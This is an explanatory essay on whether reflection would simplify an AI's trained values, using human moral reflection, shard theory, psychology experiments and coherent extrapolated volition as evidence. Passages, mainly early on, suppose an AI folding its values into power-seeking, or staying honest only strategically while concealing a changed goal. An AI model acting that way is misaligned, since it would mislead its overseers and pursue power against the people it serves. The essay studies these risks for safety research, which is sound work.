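# What human moral reflection shows about whether an AI's values would become systematic

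## What is the argument from human reflection to AI?

An AI system such as ChatGPT gets its values from training, first on human writing and then on feedback about its behaviour, rather than from a list. The result is a mixture of tendencies, such as following instructions, being brief and being kind. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, want to know what would happen to this mixture in a system that could examine its own aims. One way to guess is to look at what happens to people's values when they reflect on them.

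People also start with a mixture of values. A child learns to tell the truth, to share and to stand by friends from different adults on different occasions, and nobody checks that the lessons fit together. Some of those who later think hard about morality end up with far fewer values than they began with. A utilitarian, for instance, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and keeps promises or tells the truth because doing so usually serves that end. If reflection can reduce a person's values in this way, it may do the same to an AI whose training has left it with a similar mixture.

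The argument is an analogy that depends on three assumptions. The AI's starting values must resemble a person's in the relevant way. Reflection must tend to simplify the values of people generally, not just those of a few philosophers. And whatever causes this simplification in people must have a counterpart in the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) gives a minimal version of the argument in *AI Goals Forecast*, a document written to accompany the AI 2027 scenario. He writes that humans develop ideologies and moralities, and that "AIs might do similarly upon reflection". He puts this in a catch-all category of "other goals", and adds that for most specific goals of this kind it is hard to explain plausibly why an AI would acquire them.

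In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, explained why the question matters for safety. He expects an early general-purpose AI to learn some values that its users approve of, such as honesty and obedience, and others that they approve of only in some settings, such as curiosity or getting access to more tools. It would also learn a few that they dislike but reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy when it is not. Such an AI would probably behave acceptably, because seizing power would conflict with many of its values at once, and the undesirable values would prevail mostly where the others had little bearing on the choice.

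The mixture of values therefore offers some protection, which simplification could remove. An AI that cares about curiosity, tools and stockpiled resources might come to treat them all as instances of gaining power over the world. Its older, acceptable values would then matter only as far as they served the new one. Ngo gives the human example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty only ever mattered because it was useful, and starts lying whenever a lie helps.

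Some simplifications would be harmless or better. In Ngo's account, an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might simplify these values into benevolence towards other agents. But developers could not predict which simplification would occur or easily notice it afterwards. An AI that has stopped valuing honesty for its own sake may stay honest for strategic reasons, much as a politician may keep promising to govern well and only think seriously about what to do with power after winning the election.

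### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers' standard account of how moral reflection proceeds began as a remark about logic. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that we justify rules of deduction by checking them against the inferences we accept, and justify inferences by checking them against the rules. He thought this circle was virtuous. The reference entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes his description of justification as the delicate task of "making mutual adjustments between rules and accepted inferences". We amend a rule if it licenses an inference we will not accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we will not amend.

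John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgements, which are those she makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that would explain these judgements and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgement clash, she changes one of them, and she reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree. Anyone who tests a principle against an awkward example is probably using this method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and more philosophers use it than endorse it by name.

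Reflective equilibrium has a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, a person keeps nearly all her initial judgements and finds principles that match them, correcting a few irregularities. Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares this to writing a grammar that captures what a speaker already knows how to do. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about what a person is or how societies work, for example. She may have to give up any of her initial judgements. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points". He doubted that anyone could ever finish the process, because it requires considering every plausible principle.

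Reflective equilibrium does not fix how many principles a person ends up with, which bears directly on whether an AI's values would become systematic. Knight says that narrow equilibrium systematizes judgements "in parsimonious fashion", but he also insists that people may combine the parts of existing theories they find most attractive into hybrid theories. A person with six principles and a way of ordering them can be in equilibrium just as a utilitarian can.

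The other feature is a dispute about how far a person's initial judgements determine where reflection leads her. Knight borrows a distinction from the philosopher Michael DePaul. On the conservative reading, a person revises her judgements only to remove conflicts among them, and she keeps the ones she holds more strongly. Her initial commitments then determine the outcome, and DePaul remarks that "perhaps a machine" could do the remaining work. On the radical reading, which both men prefer, she may change any judgement if reflection leads her to, however strongly she held it, and experiences such as watching a film can legitimately change her mind. If capable minds reflect in the radical sense, developers who knew everything an AI valued at the end of training could still predict rather little about what it would value later.

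### Ngo's account of value systematization

Reflective equilibrium is a theory of how a person can come to hold moral views for good reasons. Ngo's essay makes a causal conjecture that minds which start with many values will tend to reorganize them, whether or not they are justified in doing so. He defines value systematization as the process by which an agent comes to treat its existing values as instances of simpler and "more broadly-scoped" values. By values, he means things the agent wants for their own sake. Goals are outcomes that realize those values, such as a successful career, and strategies are means that the agent will drop once they stop working. He admits that the boundaries between these categories are fuzzy. Systematization matters because it can turn a value into a mere strategy, as happened to honesty for the new utilitarian.

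The model comes from the history of science. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and mathematicians came to see Euclid's geometry as one case of a broader geometry that doesn't need his fifth postulate. Evolutionary theory explained many separate facts about animal behaviour with the single idea of traits that raise genetic fitness. Ngo thinks utilitarianism is related to ordinary morality in a similar way, because it covers many of the old intuitions and gives clear answers in cases where those intuitions conflicted or didn't settle the question.

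The parallel with science fails in one respect, because a scientist weighs a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, and there are no data that a set of values has to fit. In Ngo's account, simplicity is instead weighed against conservatism, the pull towards keeping the values and goals one already has. Every systematization gains simplicity by giving up some conservatism, and agents differ in how much they will give up. Utilitarians give up a lot, since their principle requires them to abandon many judgements that almost everybody shares, and Ngo infers that the people who adopt it care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

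Simplicity and conservatism are both hard to define precisely. Whether a value is simple depends on the concepts an agent already has: "doing what God wants" is a simple value for a believer but a bizarre one for an atheist. A simple value may also require complicated planning, as utilitarianism does, so adopting one may not make a mind simpler overall. And a mind that learns cannot be completely conservative about its values. In a later essay, *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo imagines a medieval theist whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who then discovers that neither souls nor heaven exist. The theist can drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. To keep it unchanged, they would have to base their decisions on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God existed.

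Without a way to measure an agent's conservatism or its preference for simplicity, the account can fit almost any outcome after the fact. One could explain that an agent kept all its values because it was conservative, or gave them up because it preferred simplicity. Ngo calls the idea speculative and asks for help making it less so. For now, it is better read as a description of these competing tendencies than as a prediction of which will prevail.

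Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn as much reward as valuing resources. If valuing money is also simpler, the broader value may gradually weaken. Similarly, people can start by caring about friendship in general and come to care mainly about a few particular friends.

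Broadening and narrowing can work together. If an agent folds nine of its ten values into one, the tenth makes up a large share of the remaining complexity, and the easiest way to simplify further is to discard it. An acceptable value that did not fit the pattern could be lost this way even if there was no argument against it. Narrowing can also favour safety. If an AI behaves well only as a means to a hidden goal, and that goal hardly ever affects what it does, wanting the good behaviour directly may be simpler.

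Since 2023, Ngo has moved away from the view that the process naturally ends in a single simple goal. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as parties that bargain with one another. The wish to systematize is one of these parties, so one simple goal takes over completely only in the limiting case where that wish has overwhelming bargaining power. *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) describes goals as detailed, local pictures of how an agent wants the world to be, closer to an architect's idea of a cathedral than to a formula that scores every possible world.

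### Coherence, simplicity and convergence

Arguments about reflection often treat three claims as one: that reflection makes values coherent, so that following them no longer requires conflicting or self-defeating actions; that it makes values fewer and broader; and that it leads different people, or one person reflecting by different routes, to the same values. Only the second claim describes systematization, though the subtitle of Ngo's 2023 essay, "how values become coherent (and misaligned)", may lead readers to confuse it with the first. His later work separates the two. *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds* (2025) describes an agent as coherent to the extent that its disagreeing parts can still act together, regardless of how many parts it has. For example, a person might settle an inner conflict and stick to the decision.

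An old example shows how the claims differ. Anna values honesty and protecting her friends. A friend is hiding upstairs when a man who means to kill her knocks and asks whether she is in. Silence would give the friend away, so Anna can protect her only by lying. As things stand, Anna's two values conflict and so are not coherent. Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant argued over a case like this in 1797, and Kant held that even here a lie would be wrong.

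Anna could add an exception to her rule against lying for cases where someone would use the truth to kill. A commenter on *Value systematization* pointed out that people can settle conflicts between rules this way, and that each decision changes where the rule applies, just as a chess expert's rules become more detailed and gain exceptions with practice. Anna would still have two values, but she would be clearer about where each applies. Kokotajlo describes the same structure in an AI, an "if-else compromise", in which the system pursues one goal when some condition holds and another otherwise.

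Or she could conclude that what she cared about all along was people's welfare. On that view, she should tell the lie because it saves a life, and honesty and friendship become useful habits that she can set aside when they do harm. Ngo calls this systematization.

Or she could adopt no rule and decide each case as it comes, judging today that the life matters more than the lie. In an exchange with Ngo beneath the essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that someone who decides this way still has a procedure, because she in effect adds up what is at stake for each value and acts on the larger total. Ngo answered that people who live by moral rules reject that kind of sum, and that until they systematize, the right way to handle a conflict between two rules is not well defined. He has a point about the conflict, but Anna's exception also defines the answer, at least for this case, without a broader value.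 Ngo's reply gives her a reason to revise her values somehow, but leaves open whether she should end up with fewer.

Anna lies to the man at the door whichever course she takes, so her answer doesn't show an onlooker which one she took. Suppose instead that a police officer knocks, and the friend upstairs has confessed to Anna that she injured a cyclist and drove away. If Anna has adopted the exception, she tells the truth, because nobody is threatening to kill anyone. If she has adopted the welfare principle, she has to estimate how an arrest would affect the cyclist, other road users and her friend, and she will lie if she expects that to do more good overall. She would do the same for a stranger. If she decides case by case, she could lie or tell the truth, but her values are coherent only if she treats like cases alike. If she would hide her friend on Monday and give her up on Tuesday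 with nothing changed, her values still conflict.

The same person, starting with the same two values, has thus reached three different outcomes. Two are coherent as far as these cases go, and only one is simpler than where she began. Simplicity would not guarantee agreement between people either, since someone else might reduce morality to a single rule against deceiving anyone and tell the murderer where the friend is. People could also agree without simplifying their values, because everyone who reflected for long enough might settle on the same two values with the same list of exceptions. Even a single value can leave an agent without clear instructions. For example, "produce the most welfare" does not specify whether to aim for the highest total or the highest average when an act changes how many people there will be.

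Forecasts about AI differ in which of these claims they depend on, and evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A capable AI would plausibly resolve conflicts among its values that kept defeating its own plans, but this only supports the claim that its values would become coherent. Its developers might be content with a coherent AI that had forty acceptable values and many exceptions to them. The danger that Ngo described in 2023 requires the values to become fewer and broader. Proposals to have an AI act on what people would want after ideal reflection, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition of 2004, depend on how much the results of that reflection would agree.

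## Do people who reflect end up with fewer and broader values?

Some people clearly do end up with fewer and broader values, and utilitarians are the main example in *Value systematization*. But utilitarians have to accept many conclusions that other people find repugnant, such as that a surgeon should kill one healthy patient if his organs would save five others and there were no further bad effects. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) remark in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, their study of utilitarian psychology, that utilitarians have never been more than a tiny minority. If utilitarianism were the only example, systematization might just be a habit of a few unusual people.

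Ngo therefore gives other examples, where people give up less of what they already valued. Someone who cares about herself and the people around her may come to care about a far wider circle. Someone who objects to many separate ways humans harm nature may become an environmentalist. A child who wants to win games may grow up to want to achieve something on a large scale. Ngo also thinks many Westerners have come to judge actions mainly by whether they hurt anybody, and now see their other moral concerns as useful only for preventing harm.

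In most of these examples the values become broader, but it's less clear that they become fewer. A woman whose concern has widened to include strangers usually still loves her own children more than other people's. An environmentalist still cares about her friends and her career. Only the utilitarian, and perhaps the person who judges everything by harm, has stopped caring about some older values for their own sake. People can widen their moral circle without this change, which is the one Ngo fears in an AI.

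The examples are also nearly all moral ones. Ngo points out that people rarely want to systematize their taste in food. Someone who likes olives and strong coffee doesn't look for a principle behind those tastes, and if she found one, she wouldn't start eating foods she disliked because they fit it. He suspects that morality is unusual because moving from caring about one's own welfare to caring about others' is already a kind of systematizing. Even if reflection did simplify people's moral values, most of what they care about might stay just as varied.

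### Values that depend on context

In 2022, the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, according to which human minds normally have many separate values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the thought of telling a joke. Repeated often enough, this produces a "shard", a learned influence that pushes the person towards friendly behaviour in similar situations. Pope and Turner call shards values, using the word more broadly than Ngo does, because a shard need not be something the person cares about for its own sake.

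Pope and Turner apply the idea to a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which a person walking past a pond sees a small child drowning. Most people would wade in to save the child, even if it ruined an expensive pair of shoes, yet few of them give the same amount of money to save a child in a distant country. Singer argues that people should help the distant child too, because distance makes no moral difference. Pope and Turner use the case to explain why people behave as they do. Most of the occasions on which helping a child felt rewarding happened face to face, so seeing a child in trouble activates a much stronger influence than reading about one.

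This also explains, in their view, why every neat moral theory seems to meet a counterexample. Someone thinking about charity may decide that morality means saving as many lives as possible, which fits the values active at that moment. Then a friend describes a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one, and the case activates other values, which the theory left out. If this is right, the counterexample doesn't show that she needs a cleverer theory, because any theory she writes down in one context may leave out values that matter to her in another.

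Pope and Turner concede that their account leaves out people who revise their morality by doing philosophy. This omission matters a lot here, because Singer's argument sometimes does persuade readers to start giving money to distant strangers. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience and found a similar gap. The theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but it doesn't address "top-down" influences on learning, which may make values less tied to particular situations. Shard theory gives a plausible account of the mixture of values people start with, but explains much less about how reflection changes it.

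### Can separate values stop conflicting without merging?

Shards can interfere with each other, and a mind that noticed this would have a reason to change. Turner gives the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs while working, it does worse at work and ends up with less money for diamonds and less time and money for dogs. Stopping would serve both values. Reflection could therefore remove the daydreaming without making the agent care less about dogs or decide that dogs and diamonds are instances of some broader good.

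Turner accepts that an agent which removed every such conflict might end up choosing as if it were maximizing a single score. But dogs and diamonds would both count towards that score, so in the terms of Anna's case, the agent would have become coherent and still have two values. It would also reject any way of combining them if it could foresee results it now finds absurd, such as a universe filled with minimal objects that technically count as dogs.

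People have views about their own motives, and they can reflect on those views too. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that a person might happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than another, but would want to remain a good person. He thinks people acquire these preferences about preferences partly from how others respond to them, and partly by checking which of their preferences they still endorse when they judge them by those same preferences. A person who reflects in this way could strengthen some shards and weaken others without needing one master value.

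Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory, but he thinks its defenders underrate how much could be lost in such a process. If several shards together determine what an agent does, some combinations of shards may leave others with almost no influence. Honesty might remain one of the agent's values yet never change a decision, because other values always outweigh it. This would be about as bad for safety as the new utilitarian's discovery that honesty had only ever been valuable as a means.

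In the discussion beneath *Value systematization*, Thane Ruthenis described how a value might disappear altogether. He imagines a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The killing would always lose him more money and power than the thrill is worth, so he may as well train himself out of the urge and save the effort of considering it. He would then have fewer values, but none of them would be broader than before. An AI could lose honesty in the same way, without forming a general principle that explained why honesty didn't matter.

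Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubted in the same discussion that systematization changes people as much as they believe. Many people who call themselves hardcore utilitarians don't seem to him to be so. He sees a "somewhat confused verbal part" that conflicts with other parts of the mind and sometimes suppresses them. On this view, the convert to utilitarianism has changed what she says about her values but keeps her old attachments to honesty and to her friends. She may even have become less coherent, because her new theory conflicts with much of what motivates her.

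Kulveit was answering Ngo's observation that some people systematize far more than others who are just as intelligent. That difference probably exists, but it could be mostly in how people talk. Kahane and colleagues note that even avowed utilitarians admit they fall short of treating everyone's welfare equally. A utilitarian who spends more on her daughter than on strangers may be failing to live up to the only value she has, or her love for her daughter may be a separate value that she had before she read any philosophy. Asking her would not settle which, because her answer would come from the part of her that adopted the theory.

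### Evidence from experiments

The two accounts differ on how a person is likely to respond when a general principle clashes with her judgement about a case. If reflection tends to systematize values, we should expect her to often keep the principle and change the judgement. If shard theory is right about counterexamples, we should expect the case to activate values that the principle left out, and her confidence in the principle to fall.

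In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested how people respond to a clash of this sort. They had 195 people read six short stories online and judge what the characters should do. For about half of them, the last story was the surgeon's dilemma, in which nearly everyone says it is wrong to take the organs. The others never saw that dilemma. Everyone then used a slider to rate how far they agreed that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people usually agree strongly with this.

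Those who had just judged the surgeon agreed with the principle less. Among the 67 participants who came back about six hours later, the gap between the groups was about 0.8 standard deviations at first, which psychologists consider large, and still about 0.6 when they returned. Horne and colleagues repeated the experiment with 373 new people, 117 of whom they could use for the comparison over time, and found the same effects. They also added groups who saw the principle only in the later session, when the surgeon was no longer on the screen. Even then, if one person who had read about the surgeon and one who had not were picked at random, the first would agree less with the principle about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

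This is good evidence that people adjust their moral beliefs to make them fit together, even when nobody asks them to, so it supports the claim about coherence. It doesn't support the claim about simplification, because the participants moved away from a simple, broad principle after a single awkward case. The result fits shard theory's argument about counterexamples, but if the surgeon's case had only briefly activated some values, agreement with the principle should have recovered by the evening. It didn't, so the participants seem to have learned something general from the case and kept it.

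Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from it. Participants always judged the surgeon before they saw the principle, so they could make their views consistent only by doubting the principle. If they had endorsed the principle first, they might have judged the surgeon more leniently. Also, as Horne and colleagues acknowledge, some people may not ordinarily think of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". For them, the story may have clarified what the wording implied without changing their values.

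Coherence also requires people to treat like cases alike, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. Philosophers have discussed one pair of dilemmas for decades. In both, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the second, she can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs like this to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which dilemma came first.

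The order substantially affected judgments, and it affected philosophers as much as everyone else. Among philosophers, 73 per cent rated the two acts as morally equal when they saw the push first, compared with 54 per cent when they saw the switch first. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) gives figures of 75 and 50 per cent for those with doctorates and a background in ethics. The philosophers then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and which would therefore justify treating the push as worse. Of those who had seen the switch first, 62 per cent supported the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen the push first.

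These philosophers appear to have been fitting their principles to their judgements, as reflective equilibrium recommends. But their judgements depended partly on which story came first, so their principles did too. A person could follow this method conscientiously on two days, with the stories in a different order each day, and arrive at two different principles, each consistent with the judgements she had just made.

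Philosophers had often replied to experiments on the general public by arguing that trained people would do better, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the "expertise defense". Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this defence in several ways. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The study asked half of each group to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

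Across all participants, 45 per cent rated the push and the switch equally when the push came first, compared with 24 per cent when the switch came first. This order effect was no smaller among people who had time to reflect, or among philosophers, including those who said they were experts on these dilemmas or had already held a stable opinion about them. Wording had an even larger effect. In a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with other people's lives, 79 per cent of the philosophers preferred the gamble when the description mentioned how many would die, compared with 32 per cent when it mentioned how many would be saved.

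The follow-up did not reproduce the earlier effect of order on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. 59 per cent accepted it after seeing the switch dilemma first, and 62 per cent after seeing the other dilemma first. So there is stronger evidence that order changes philosophers' judgements about cases than that it changes their principles. A person's general principles may still be steadier than her reactions, and if so, relying more on principles would make her more consistent.

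In the follow-up, 39 per cent of the people told to reflect rated the two acts as equal, against 54 per cent of the others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman weren't looking for this result, but it bears on whether reflection simplifies people's values. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would see no difference between the push and the switch, so a short period of reflection led people further from that view and towards drawing more distinctions. However, participants in the reflection group typically spent only a minute or two on each dilemma, while the conversions that Ngo describes may take years.

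Kahane and colleagues provide the best evidence that longer study makes a difference. They divide utilitarian thinking into two parts: willingness to harm innocent people when this produces more good overall, and impartial concern for everyone's welfare, including that of strangers, even when it requires great personal sacrifice. Classical utilitarianism requires both. To see whether ordinary people who accept one also tend to accept the other, the researchers wrote 77 statements with the help of 11 professional philosophers and asked 960 people online how much they agreed with each. They then analyzed statistically which answers tended to go together and reduced the list to a short questionnaire.

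In the general public, willingness to harm and impartial concern were independent, so knowing that someone would sacrifice one person to save five tells you little about whether they think the rich should give most of their money away. Willingness to harm was correlated with mild psychopathic traits, while impartial concern was correlated with empathy and with being more religious. Kahane and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who approved of sacrificing one to save five were no more likely than others to approve of a useful lie. These people had relaxed one rule without adopting a general view that rules matter only for their results. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review published in 2024, likewise reports that answers to sacrificial dilemmas are correlated with willingness to harm but not reliably with impartial concern.

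The separation may not hold everywhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, a 2026 study that used a Chinese version of the questionnaire, reports a reliability of 0.89 for the whole set of nine statements. Reliability here measures how strongly answers to the different statements correlate. Given the figures for the two parts, it would be only about 0.7 if the parts were unrelated, so they were probably correlated in this sample. This could be an artifact of the scoring. Agreeing with any of the statements counts as utilitarian, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score highly on both parts.

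Kahane and colleagues found that the two parts were closely associated among moral philosophers, who tended to accept both or reject both. We would expect this if studying ethics led people to see separate attitudes as consequences of a single theory. But the association doesn't mean that most philosophers had simplified their values, because those who rejected both parts may hold any number of other values. It also doesn't show that study produced the pattern. People who already have both attitudes may be more likely to find utilitarianism attractive and make a career of defending it. Philosophers also know which answers their theory requires, so Kulveit's doubt applies to them as much as to anyone. To find out what study does, researchers would have to question students before their first ethics course and again years later, and check whether their conduct had changed along with their answers.

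## Would better reflection lead to a single endpoint?

The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study changed their answers with the order of the stories, even when they were told to reflect. Someone who trusts reflection could reply that this is a failing of human reasoners, and that a person with better information, far more time and a steadier mind might overcome it. That reply leaves open which moral views she would reach, and whether other people would reach the same ones.

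The best-known proposal that depends on the answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want after this kind of improvement, rather than on moral principles chosen by its programmers. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

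The diamond case is easy because learning about the diamond would change nothing else about Fred. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code he would want an AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he might write quite different programs depending on how those years went. Even so, the present Fred would not want an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips.

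CEV extrapolates what people would want under four conditions. They would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. They would think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together". People form their views in each other's company, and what someone would want after years alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what that person wants.

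Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much they contradict each other, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one tomorrow but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with wishes at a short distance, would agree with those at a medium distance after a long education, and would find those at a long distance incomprehensible. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should need much less agreement to refrain from something than to do it, especially when distance and spread are large. Later in the paper, he is less sure that this rule belongs in the AI's starting design.

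The "coherent" in CEV refers to agreement between different people's extrapolated wishes, so the proposal needs some convergence. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect it. People disagree partly because they have the facts wrong, reason badly or act on impulses they would rather not have, and the extrapolation would correct for these. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi, add up. But he allows that the extrapolation might find nothing that humanity wants in common, in which case the AI should not force an answer. He would also accept several possible endpoints, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

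CEV does not need people's wishes to become simple, and Yudkowsky, who proposed it, did not expect reflection to reduce many values to one. He thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality exists. He was scathing about plans to give an AI four great moral principles or ten commandments, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the AI would disregard any left off the list. For example, it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

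### Is there a right way to idealize someone?

CEV assumes that what Fred would want after all this improvement is reasonably definite. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. This view had been his best guess about the nature of value, and he still has some sympathy for it.

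His argument starts with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a particular place in its code. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and check there that its goal had stayed the same. People have a jumble of desires, habits and beliefs rather than a goal written in one place, and idealization has to turn these into a definite set of values. We can't test idealization by asking whether it preserved a person's true values, because on this view her true values are whatever it produces.

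This matters because the idealized person might be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of tiny mirrored machines bouncing light around in intricate patterns. This being can explain the appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness, and it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have understood something that he can't, or it may have lost touch with everything he cares about. Carlsmith asks what could make one of these descriptions right.

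A reflection procedure that gave a person all the relevant facts would correct mistakes like Fred's, but it would not settle conflicts between things that the person values for their own sake. Even if Anna knew everything about the murderer at her door, her friend and the effects of lying, she would still have to choose between adding an exception to her rule and adopting the welfare principle. The order in which she learned the facts might also affect her choice. Someone may take up Stoic philosophy and libertarian politics because of whom they happened to fall in love with, and Carlsmith sees no guarantee that a better-informed mind would be free of such accidents.

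The facts also don't determine how much weight simplicity should have against judgements about particular cases, since values, unlike scientific theories, have no independent truth to match. In a later essay, Carlsmith considers stopping when systematic reasoning leads to an unpleasant conclusion, though he goes on to defend continuing the reasoning. Some of his friends believe in an objective moral truth and accept conclusions they find horrible because of this belief. They tell him that if they stopped believing in it, they would no longer care much about consistency. If they are right about themselves, how far reflection simplifies a person's values depends partly on whether that person thinks there is a moral truth to find.

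Another answer is that the right procedure for each person is the one they actually favour. But Anna may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about lying. This answer would also make it impossible to criticize her preferences about procedure, even if she favoured one that fixed her beliefs early and kept her permanently ignorant.

We might instead use the procedure that her idealized self would favour, but this is circular, since we need a procedure to find out what her idealized self would favour. Requiring only that a procedure produce someone who approves of it rules out very little. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing, because it led her to pursue paperclips. Carlsmith also tries adding checks, such as having ten copies of himself spend a thousand years on each step of his reasoning, but finds no natural place to stop, since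 he could always ask for a hundred copies or a billion years. He concludes that a person has to create part of her ideal self by choosing, and can't discover it simply by working out what she would think under other conditions.

Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that the procedures might converge, in which case it matters little which we use or what order we learn things in. He has no proof that they won't, but when asked in the comments for a guess, he said he expected a lot of disagreement between different agents and "a fair amount of sensitivity to initial conditions" within each. The second reply is to tolerate some vagueness. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Similarly, Carlsmith's possible idealized selves may disagree about much, though none of them wants to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks. If nearly all of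 them reject something, he has a good reason to reject it now.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, proposed in the same comments that people should idealize themselves in "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". A slightly wiser Anna, whom the present Anna trusts, would decide how to become wiser still. Yudkowsky had similarly written in 2004 that extrapolation must build up from a person's current self and can't begin from a definition of wisdom that only her wiser self would give. Working in small steps avoids the circle, because every step begins from someone who already exists. It doesn't guarantee a single endpoint, since Anna might trust several next steps, each leading to a different later Anna. Christiano accepts that even the simplest steps involve value judgements. He thinks the method is most useful for escaping urgent problems, such as the risk of extinction,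 and that the hard questions about which idealization is best would remain afterwards.

### Would people agree with one another?

Even if each person had one definite endpoint, different people might have different ones. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) raises this possibility in response to Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that an AI with slightly wrong values and enough power would leave a future worth almost nothing. For instance, an AI that didn't share the human dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. Carlsmith says that some of his friends would be content with such a future. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, those friends would be as dangerous as the AI if they had the same power, unless reflection changed their minds.

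Yudkowsky could answer that reflection would make people's values converge, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Much of what people want is for themselves and their families. If Bob and Sally each mainly want good things for themselves, it is unclear why learning more would give them a common aim.

Simplifying people's values might even make those values diverge. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that moral systems mostly agree about everyday matters such as theft and charity, because people designed them to fit the same familiar cases, but disagree wildly when extended to extreme ones. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both might pay for the same hospital, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian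 would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Two ordinary people with dozens of values each will probably have many in common, but if each person reduces those values to one, they may end up sharing none. Carlsmith still thinks that many people would do far better with the future than an AI whose goal was paperclips, and he traces much of the danger to the assumption that someone will have total power.

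Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are also sceptical about convergence. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement doesn't show that people share ultimate aims. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both support curing diseases. If technology could reshape lives much more precisely, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would consider this a poor life.

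Some of today's agreement is also due to outside pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that moral progress may have similar causes. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies or made trade easier. If so, they might stop spreading once conditions change.

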